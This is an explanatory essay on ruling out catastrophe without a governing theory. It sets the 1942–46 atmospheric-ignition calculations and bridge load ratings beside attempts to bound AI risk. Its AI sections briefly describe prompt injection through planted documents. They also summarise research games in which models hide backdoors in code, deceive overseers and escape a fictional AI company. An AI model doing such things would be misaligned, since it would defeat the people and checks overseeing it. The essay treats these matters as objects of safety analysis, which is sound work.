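# Ruling out catastrophe when no governing theory gives a safety margin

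## What it takes to rule out a catastrophe

Ruling out a catastrophe means showing, before anyone takes the risk, that the worst outcome cannot happen or is too unlikely to worry about. In some fields, a calculation can do this. In the 1940s, physicists examined whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere by calculating the ratio between the energy that burning air would release and the energy it would lose. The developer of a large AI system has no comparable calculation. It can test the system, but this shows only how the system behaved in those tests.

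In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). The companies had not shown that the models were dangerous, but they had no figure for how far from dangerous the models were. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Developers also have no finished method to borrow from their own field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk standards were written when systems were narrow and single-purpose, and that there is no stable scientific consensus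 on the newer general ones.

That leaves the question of whether anything short of a full theory could still put a ceiling on the danger.

### Bounds and margins on a bridge

An upper bound on a quantity is a value it cannot exceed, and a lower bound is a value it cannot fall below. We can often establish an upper bound without knowing the quantity itself, which is called a bounding argument. For example, suppose a single-lane bridge is 60 metres long and open only to trucks that are 15 metres long and weigh at most 40 tonnes. Nose to tail, no more than five trucks can fit even partly on the bridge, so the traffic on it never weighs more than 200 tonnes.

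The 200 tonnes mean little until someone sets them against what the bridge can bear. Engineers do so with a load rating. According to StructuralWiki's *Load rating*, they subtract the dead load (the demand from the structure itself) from the capacity and divide the remainder by the live load, which is the traffic. If the bridge can bear 900 tonnes in all and its own weight accounts for 500, then

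rating factor = (capacity − dead load) / live load = (900 − 500) / 200 = 2.

The bridge is adequate for its traffic if its rating is above 1, and engineers post a weight limit if it is below 1. Engineers calculate real ratings from the forces in each part of the structure rather than total tonnages, but the calculation has the same form.

The factor of 2 is a safety margin, the gap between the worst case considered and the point where catastrophe becomes possible. The margin can also be expressed as a difference, here 200 tonnes. Calculating it requires an upper bound on the load and a lower bound on the strength. A factor of 2 based on the average truck instead of the heaviest, or on typical steel instead of the weakest, would not rule out catastrophe.

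The choice of danger point is partly a judgment. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Definition of Load Ratings* defines two load limits for a bridge. The inventory rating is the load that can safely use the bridge indefinitely. The operating rating is the maximum permissible live load, and unlimited traffic at that level shortens the bridge's life. An engineer who quotes a margin has to state which rating it refers to.

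The 900-tonne figure, unlike the truck count, rests on structural mechanics, a tested account of how load can break a bridge. It lets the engineer assign a worst-case value to every property of the steel and concrete that enters the calculation. A governing theory here means a tested theory that lists every route to the bad outcome and gives a largest possible value for each unknown. Listing every route is the demanding part. A ship that hits a pier can bring down a bridge with a rating factor of 2, because a load rating covers only traffic.

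A bounding argument can work with much less. The truck count needs only a length, a weight limit and some arithmetic, so such arguments are attractive where no governing theory exists. But the truck count supplies only the 200 tonnes. Somebody still has to find the 400 tonnes, the level at which catastrophe becomes possible, and for AI the equivalent level is often harder to find.

### How developers make and test a large AI model

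A large AI model is a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, most of them "weights" that set the strength of the connections inside it. Developers train the model instead of writing its behaviour by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, they feed it huge quantities of text, images or other data, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and by rewarding the outputs they want. The finished model works, but it comes with no explanation of how, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. This is the main reason nobody has a governing theory to apply.

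Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer can calculate this figure before anyone knows what the model can do, so it is a natural basis for a bound. It excludes the compute a model uses when answering, which has produced a growing share of recent progress.

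An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a set of controls, so it can pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or what effects it may have. When a model succeeds at a hard task, evaluators learn a lower bound on its ability, but they need an upper bound to show that it is safe.

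### Harm by people and harm by the system

AI can contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the system helps, for instance by finding a flaw in a power company's software. In autonomous harm, the system's own actions cause damage that nobody asked for, either through error or because training produced a goal that its makers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, and they add a third group, systemic risks, which come from the spread of AI through society. One example is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

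Many bounds limit either the harm an AI agent can do through its own actions or the harm people can do with a model's help, but not both. If engineers prove that an agent can send only commands from an approved list, they limit the harm it can do by sending commands, but a saboteur can still ask the same model in a chat window which substations matter most. Research suggests that filtering texts about dangerous pathogens out of the training data can keep a model from acquiring that knowledge. This gives a would-be poisoner less help, but it doesn't change the chance that an agent switches off the wrong power line.

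There are also mixed cases, where the agent's actions carry out an attacker's intent. For example, an attacker can plant instructions in a document that the agent will read. An argument that assumes honest inputs fails here, even if it covers only the agent's own actions.

Misuse is probably the harder of the two to enumerate. Risk standards ask developers to consider "foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues find the frameworks for doing so immature, particularly for the most capable systems, whose abilities depend on the prompt, the available tools and the surrounding software. Most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a bound on the risk, because a catastrophe may come from a scenario nobody listed.

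### An agent in charge of a power grid

Very different arguments are easier to compare on a single case, here a hypothetical AI agent that operates a region's electricity grid. Once a minute, the agent decides whether to start a reserve plant, open a line, cut off a district, or leave everything alone, which adds up to 525,600 decisions a year. It also writes advice for the human operators in the control room, for example on what an alarm means or which line can go out of service for repair. The catastrophe to rule out is a grid collapse that lasts months.

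Both halves of the job have real but more modest counterparts. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, put an AI tool named the Optimizer into live operation between January and May 2025. *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Swissgrid's own account, written by Steiner, describes a system that forecasts the imbalance between generation and consumption, selects the cheapest offers of control energy (the power that holds the grid's frequency at 50 hertz) and activates them fully automatically. Human operators oversee the system and regularly check the results. The Optimizer has only this one task, whereas the imagined agent is responsible for the whole grid.

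Argonne National Laboratory, a US research centre, tested an advisory assistant named GridMind on standard models of power grids. GridMind uses large language models, which produce text, to explain outcomes to operators and help them decide. Trusted conventional tools supply the numbers and recommendations, which are checked before the operator sees them. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by California ISO, the state's main grid operator, describes a pilot project in which a language model is to help the operator's staff handle requests for planned maintenance.

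A real power grid has come close to this catastrophe. In February 2021, after days of blackouts in Texas, officials at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, said the grid had been "seconds and minutes" from a failure that could have left people without power for months (The Texas Tribune, 2021). Operators had seen signs that huge amounts of supply were being lost, so they began cutting customers off deliberately. They meant to rotate the outages, but for millions of people the outages lasted days. Forbidding the agent ever to cut the power would therefore not rule out catastrophe, because doing nothing is sometimes the dangerous choice.

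Part of this case has something close to a governing theory. Engineers can calculate how power will flow, and how the frequency will change, if a given line opens. But they have no theory that predicts which line the agent will open, what it will write to a tired operator, or whether the operator will act on the message.

The sheer number of decisions sets a hard standard. Let *p* be an upper bound on the chance that any one decision brings the grid down, where a collapse that several decisions cause together counts against the one that tips it over. The chance that the agent's decisions cause a collapse within the year can be no larger than the sum of the single chances:

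annual risk ≤ 525,600 × *p*.

The bound holds whether or not the decisions are independent. If *p* is one in a million, the bound on the annual risk is 0.53, which is too high to be reassuring. For this argument to guarantee an annual risk below one in a million, *p* would have to be below 1.9 × 10⁻¹², or roughly one in 526 billion. The count of decisions also excludes advice.

### Three questions for any bound

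Whatever an argument about the grid agent draws on, be it physics, computing power, program proofs or statistics, the same three questions apply to it:

1. What must one assume?
2. Does the bound lie below the level of danger?
3. Would anyone notice if an assumption failed?

In one crude proposal, for example, engineers install software between the agent and the grid to block any command that would change supply or demand by more than 50 megawatts.

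The proposal rules out a catastrophe only if several assumptions hold. The blocking software must have no relevant bugs, every command must pass through it, and the meter readings it relies on must be accurate. It must be impossible for the agent or an intruder to alter the software. Another assumption is easy to miss because it concerns people. No operator can, on the agent's advice, type in by hand a command that the software would have blocked.

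Even if all of that holds, the bound may still be too weak. Forty decisions of 50 megawatts in the same direction take forty minutes and add up to 2,000 megawatts. If the region holds 2,000 megawatts in reserve, the agent can use up all of it within the hour without breaking the rule, because the rule limits each decision and not the total. Engineers can calculate how large a total is dangerous and tighten the rule to fit. But they can't do the same for the advice, because nobody knows how persuasive a text has to be to lead a competent operator to make a disastrous mistake.

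A broken assumption can go unnoticed unless something checks for it, just as an overweight truck can cross a bridge unnoticed if the road has no scale. Power companies may lack such checks. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI in the industry. It cites an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey, but if it is even roughly right, a broken assumption could stay hidden among half a million decisions for a long time. The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Analysing a log for a day may catch a slow drift in the agent's behaviour, but it would be too slow for an emergency like the one in Texas, where operators had minutes.

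## How physicists bounded the risk of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and the nuclei of two nitrogen atoms can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. A bomb might heat the air enough to start this fusion. If the energy released heated the neighbouring air enough to cause more fusion, the burning could spread through the whole atmosphere.

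Emil Konopinski also attended, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), and he later worked on the problem at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the detailed answer in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report. They derived a safety margin without any measurement of the reaction that worried them most. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) retells the report's argument and reprints its main graph.

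### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which nuclear reactions add energy to a patch of hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy out of it. If the gain is larger at some temperature, air that hot stays hot and can ignite its surroundings. If the loss is larger at every temperature, the burning dies out no matter what started it, so ruling out catastrophe doesn't require knowing how hot a bomb makes the air.

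They could not calculate the gain exactly, so they made it a policy to exaggerate the danger wherever they were in doubt.

The main candidate for igniting the atmosphere was nitrogen reacting with nitrogen, because oxygen and argon nuclei are much more stable and yield little energy. The three physicists also considered nitrogen reacting with hydrogen, since intense heating over the sea could raise clouds of steam. They then considered what happens when the particles from one reaction strike fresh nitrogen. Experimenters had already fired neutrons and alpha particles (helium nuclei) at nitrogen. Even at their most reactive, these particles were only about a sixteenth as likely to react as the physicists assumed two nitrogen nuclei would be.

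Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. Merging completely into silicon releases the most energy, but this is rare, and the energy leaves as gamma rays, which don't help keep the reaction going. The most energetic of the other reactions produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which carry 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) between them, about two million times as much energy as burning one molecule of methane releases. The physicists assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

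The remaining unknown was how often the nuclei react. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area of one nucleus for another, in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured it for two nitrogen nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, which assumes that any two nuclei that touch will react. One version of their calculation kept this value at all speeds, although it is far too high for slow nuclei, whose positive charges push them apart. Another version reduced it for collision energies below 8.6 MeV, using George Gamow's theory of how often a nucleus gets through this electrical barrier.

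These values determine the gain. Each nitrogen nucleus gains energy at an average rate of

gain = ½ × *N* × *σ* × *v* × *Q*,

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, *σ* the cross section, *v* the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* the energy per reaction. The half is there because two nuclei share the energy of each reaction. In ordinary air, *N* is about 4 × 10¹⁹. Physicists state very high temperatures as energies, and a temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees Celsius. At that temperature *v* is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, so

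gain = ½ × (4 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) × (1.9 × 10⁹) × 17.7 ≈ 1.3 million MeV per second.

The energy loss comes from the electrons. In air this hot, they have separated from their nuclei, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus emits X-rays called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape. The three physicists again made a pessimistic assumption, that the reactions heat only the nuclei and the electrons gain energy only by colliding with them. This keeps the electrons cooler than the nuclei, so they radiate less. For each temperature of the nuclei, the physicists found the electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

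They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It is large in moderately hot air and shrinks as the temperature rises, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the physicists calling this shrinking "disquieting".

The true ratio is higher than 1.6 as long as the assumptions really are pessimistic, because the calculation compares an exaggerated gain with an understated loss. The assumption about the cross section is the most open to doubt. The size of a nucleus is not a strict upper limit, since two nuclei can resonate at certain energies and react more readily. Because the gain is proportional to the cross section, the comparison would have failed near 10 MeV if the true value there had been above 3.2 barns. Wiescher calls the 2-barn estimate crude but thinks it was most likely a reliable upper limit.

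### Bomb size and electron cooling

Even if the true cross section had been above 3.2 barns, a bomb would still have had to heat a large region of air to around 10 MeV. An alpha particle keeps the burning going only if it gives up its energy inside the hot region. The three physicists estimated that it travels about 57 metres before giving up its energy, so the hot region would need at least that radius.

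The bomb would have to heat a ball of air with a radius of 57 metres, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the nuclei have an average energy of 15 MeV each, or 6 × 10³² MeV in all, not counting the electrons. Splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to split more than 1,000 tonnes of material even if all the energy went into heating the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1% would, which raises the requirement to more than 100,000 tonnes, compared with about one kilogram split in the first atomic bomb.

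The physicists were more worried about a bomb that burned deuterium (heavy hydrogen), because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb. But such a bomb would still have to be enormous to ignite the atmosphere. This requirement does not depend on the nitrogen cross section, so an error in the cross section would not remove it.

Compton scattering adds another barrier. X-rays escape freely from a small ball of hot air, but in a larger ball they collide with fast electrons on the way out and take energy from them. This cools the electrons faster, and the effect grows as the burning spreads. The physicists estimated that it would stop the burning within a distance that is short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

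Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also considered a fireball so large that it would trap its radiation, as the sun does, and so stop losing energy. They argued that the trapped radiation would absorb far more energy than the reactions could supply. Batzel (1975), then director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, the air and its radiation would settle at a temperature below 0.0015 MeV, with over 99% of the energy in the radiation. That is less than one six-thousandth of the 10 MeV at which the safety factor comes closest to 1. This limit follows from the energy per reaction, so it holds however fast the reactions go.

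The three physicists called a chain reaction in air impossible in their abstract, but were more cautious in their conclusion. There they considered it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but left open a distant chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled. They also warned that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They admitted that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, and called for further work.

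### What physicists knew before the first test

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. It therefore cannot show by itself what the physicists knew when they took the risk.

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled working out in 1942 whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other, and finding it "just incredibly unlikely". Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead Los Alamos, had meanwhile taken the worry that the atmosphere might ignite to Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. Konopinski then did much better calculations at Los Alamos, and according to Bethe the matter was absolutely clear before the Trinity test. During the test, Bethe worried only that a component he had helped design would fail and the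 bomb would fizzle.

This is a memory from almost fifty years later, and Bethe had been a sceptic throughout. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus. However, Wiescher and Langanke point out that no experimental data on the relevant cross sections existed before Trinity, and conclude that nobody could yet call ignition impossible. There was better evidence for the energy losses. Wiescher reports that secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame confirmed Compton's estimates of the energy lost to radiation.

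In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He thought the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. But Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier test look riskier.

The core of the argument probably existed before Trinity. Bethe had calculated that nitrogen nuclei would rarely get through the electrical barrier, and Compton had estimated the radiation losses. It is unclear whether anyone had calculated the safety factor of 1.6 by July 1945.

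Five months before LA-602, Bethe (1946) gave the public a different version of the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even at that temperature, the most likely reactions take millions or billions of years to use up their fuel. He had also allowed for a resonance of the greatest possible strength, and the result was still many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. Bethe used the stars only as supporting evidence, because physicists' ideas about the temperatures inside them were themselves partly theoretical.

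Physicists measured the nitrogen reaction in the 1950s, using an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for the purpose. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who used it, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the reaction proved less likely than the geometric size of the nuclei implies, so the 2 barns had been a safe choice.

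Livermore's physicists repeated the calculations on computers in 1975. In the simulation Batzel describes, an explosion released 375 megatons in a small fraction of a microsecond. The physicists assumed a nitrogen cross section five times the geometric value above the electrical barrier, and still 1 barn at energies far below it. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In a model sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, reactions added only 0.006% to the energy of a 500-megaton source.

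### Compton's "three in a million"

In a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, based on a conversation with Compton, Pearl S. Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. Calculation, she wrote, "proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Three in a million was therefore the limit for going ahead, and the supposed result of the calculation was some unstated lower figure. Later retellings have garbled this. A popular version gives three in a million as the calculated chance of destroying the world, and Horgan gives "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

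Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, and that ignition was "simply impossible".

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), a paper prompted by fears about particle colliders, Kent tried to trace the origin of the figure. LA-602 contains no risk estimate and nothing from which the figure could be derived. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought the number was far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent still believes that Compton probably said something like it, because as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck. If so, we can learn from the figure what risk Compton would have accepted in wartime, but very little about the actual chance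 of igniting the atmosphere.

Bethe has the stronger argument about the calculation itself. Comparing energy gain with energy loss does not produce a probability. If the premises are true, the fire does not spread. A probability can come only from doubt about the premises or the reasoning, and apparently nobody at Los Alamos tried to estimate how likely either was to be wrong.

### A reaction left out of Castle Bravo

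Later bomb designers badly underestimated a nuclear reaction. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test named Castle Bravo. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, according to a picture caption in the *Bulletin*'s online reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950).

The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. They counted on lithium-6, which produces the fusion fuel tritium when a neutron hits it, and treated lithium-7 as practically inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, which produced a large amount of extra tritium.

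Castle Bravo shows how much one missing reaction can matter, although it is not an example of a failed bounding argument, because the 6 megatons were a forecast of the likely yield and not an upper bound. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had overlooked a reaction that multiplied the energy gain by 2.5, their safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen to 0.64, and only the other barriers would have prevented ignition. Bomb size would still have been a comfortable barrier, since heating the 57-metre ball of air would take about 23,000 megatons, or 1,500 times the yield of Castle Bravo.

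Their list omitted a reaction, as Wiescher and Langanke point out. Neutrons from the bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into carbon-14, which is radioactive. This reaction releases too little energy to ignite the atmosphere, so omitting it did not weaken the argument. But by the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

### The four parts of the argument

The ignition argument has four working parts:

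1. a closed list of the routes to catastrophe;
2. a worst-case value for each unknown;
3. a comparison of the gain with the loss, using those values;
4. an independent second barrier, in case the comparison is wrong.

Worst-case values don't protect against a reaction that nobody listed, just as they don't protect a bridge against a ship collision that nobody considered. For air, the list of reactions can be nearly complete, because air contains few elements and physicists can tell from the masses of the nuclei which reactions release energy and how much. But the designers of Castle Bravo knew the device contained lithium and still misjudged what the lithium would do.

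The comparison works only because gain and loss are in the same unit. The physicists could therefore compare the two at every temperature without having to judge separately how much burning is dangerous.

The second barrier is independent of the first only to the extent that its premises are. Compton scattering and bremsstrahlung both depend on how hot the electrons are, so if the physicists had overestimated the electron temperature, they would have overestimated both kinds of cooling. The barrier of bomb size avoids this problem, but it depends on which bombs people choose to build. Bethe considered it absolutely essential to repeat the analysis in detail before anyone tested an improved bomb.

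## What existing theories of AI can and cannot predict

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew from nuclear physics which reactions were possible in air and how much energy each could release. Some theories of AI also make accurate numerical predictions, but to rule out a catastrophe, a theory has to supply what the physicists had: a complete list of the ways it could happen, a worst-case value for each unknown, a comparison of gain with loss, and an independent second barrier.

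### Scaling laws and average error

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's average error from the resources its developer uses to train it. Researchers fit the formula to the results of earlier training runs. The error, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token probability *q*, the loss for that token is −ln *q*.

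In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the following formula to more than 400 language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The last two terms are power laws. Multiplying *N* by ten always divides its term by about 2.2, however large *N* already is. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

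For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, takes 100 times the compute and should reach 1.81. Such predictions can hold far outside the range of the data used to make them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

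But we can't infer what the model can do from a loss of 1.81. It means the typical probability the model gives to the correct token has risen from about 14% to 16%. Because the loss is an average over all text, a large change in a narrow skill can barely affect it. Suppose one token in a million comes from manuals on high-voltage switching. If the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 (very poor) to 0 (perfect), its average loss falls by only 0.000005.

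Abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Someone who knew the number of steps and the reliability of each could predict this jump, but a scaling law doesn't give either number. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on part of a programming test, but it also described a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

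The constants in the formula are best fits, not worst-case values. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the DeepMind data in 2024 and put the unavoidable loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69. If they are right, no model of this kind can reach the 1.81 that the original formula predicts for the larger model.

The physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost. Even a better fit would not allow a similar comparison for AI, because nobody knows of a level of average error at which a model becomes dangerous. Post-training and better tools can also make a model more capable without changing its pre-training loss.

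### Oversight as a contest between rated players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing opposing quantities. They studied scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, and wanted failure rates comparable to those regulators use elsewhere. The US limit for nuclear reactors, for example, is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

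They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to get around it. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

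A model's skill in one game can differ from its general ability, so the researchers rated the two separately. They measured general ability by the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They calculated its game ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini, from games between models. They expected a game rating to stay flat until a model has enough general ability to play at all, then rise in a straight line as that ability increases, and level off when more ability no longer helps. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, then tested models in four games that resemble oversight.

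| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Guard's success when the Houdini is 400 points higher in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers, who vote to expel suspects | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge in a debate between two models with opposing answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a deliberate fault in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company within five simulated months | 9.4% |

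The result for Debate looks the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more faults that worked, but those faults were no more likely to fool the Guard. The game therefore measures programming skill at least as much as deception. In Wargames, another language model narrated the events and decided whether the AI had escaped. More capable Houdinis hardly did better, perhaps because all the models used similar strategies.

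These success rates already assume that the overseers use the best number of intermediate steps. Engels and colleagues use the term nested oversight for a process in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, the game favours Guards by 400 points between models of equal ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. In a single step, the Houdini is 400 points ahead in the game and the Guard wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, every Guard is 200 points ahead of its Houdini and wins 76% of the time. All four steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76⁴, or 33%. Eight steps would reduce it to 27%, because there are more chances to fail.

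### The "Compton constant" and the 90% figure

As future work, Engels and colleagues propose estimating the probability that powerful AI will escape human control by applying their method to more realistic settings. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the limit on risk that Arthur Compton supposedly set for the first atomic test. They give that limit as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure Pearl S. Buck reported.

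The constant became news in May 2025. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark, who wrote the paper with three of his students, said he had made calculations akin to Compton's and found a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeated the figure.

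The Guardian gives no derivation for the figure. It may come from the failure rates in the games, which are 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames at a gap of 400 points. If so, the figure depends on several assumptions that the games can't test.

The first is the size of the gap between a superintelligent system and its overseer. Nobody knows whether it would be 400 points or 4,000, and the Guards generally do worse as it widens. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point lead means that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. The calculation also extends the straight lines fitted to existing models and assumes that no rating levels off. In the single-step formula, a 10% chance of success corresponds to a deficit of 382 points in the game. With an error of 200 points in either direction, the chance could be as low as 3% or as high as 26%.

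Reading the result as the probability of losing control also assumes that the system tries to escape, as the researchers instructed the Houdinis to do. A real system might have no such aim, in which case the 90% would greatly overstate the risk. It would also be too high if the overseers had other safeguards, such as the ability to cut the system's power. But a real system might find a way out that none of the four games contains.

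Errors could therefore push the estimate up or down, whereas the physicists had chosen their doubtful values to exaggerate the danger. Engels and colleagues measure both sides of the contest in one unit, so their method includes something like the comparison of gain with loss, but they have neither worst-case values for the two sides nor a complete list of ways to escape. Nested oversight doesn't supply an independent second barrier, because every step has to succeed.

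The researchers also consider the case where oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance of still having control after *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even if *p* is only 1%, this chance falls to about half after 69 attempts.

### Proofs about a network's weights

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does use worst-case values. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, which algorithm the network carries out. The paper turns such an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network answers correctly at least a certain share of the time. This is a full bounding argument, because a lower bound on accuracy is also an upper bound on the error rate.

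Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single layer and about 8,300 weights. There are only 64⁴ (roughly 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can check every one. This brute-force proof establishes an average accuracy of 99.92% and takes about 140 trillion operations.

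A large language model has too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A proof for such a model would have to cover huge numbers of inputs at once, which requires knowing how the model works.

The small networks work in a simple way. A part called the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest. Gross and colleagues used this structure to show that they only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network that gets these right also gets the related sequences right. This proof took only about 34 million operations and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%.

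To shorten the proof further, they stopped calculating some parts of the network exactly and assumed that those parts would do as much damage as possible, much as the physicists had handled the nitrogen cross section. The guarantee weakened quickly. A proof of about two million operations guaranteed only 70% accuracy, and some others guaranteed almost nothing, although the networks were as accurate as before.

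Worst-case errors compound. Gross and colleagues approximated four matrices (tables of weights) separately, each with only a small error. When they multiplied the matrices together, they had to allow for the worst possible combination of those errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In a network with 100 layers, if each layer could at worst double the error from the layer before, the bound would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. The ignition argument depends on only a few factors, so the physicists could make pessimistic assumptions about each and still have a margin left.

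Later work extended the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. They could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of these networks. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so this work extended the method to a different kind of problem but not to a larger one.

For a small enough network, researchers can list every input and use worst-case values for everything they do not understand. They can also compare the result with a requirement, because everyone agrees on what counts as the largest of four numbers. The grid agent's advice has no such specification. An accuracy guarantee would also have to be far stricter to help with the agent's commands. A guarantee of at least 95.3% accuracy allows wrong answers on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and does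 not limit how bad each one is, whereas the grid calculation required less than one disastrous decision in 500 billion.

### Which traits spread during training

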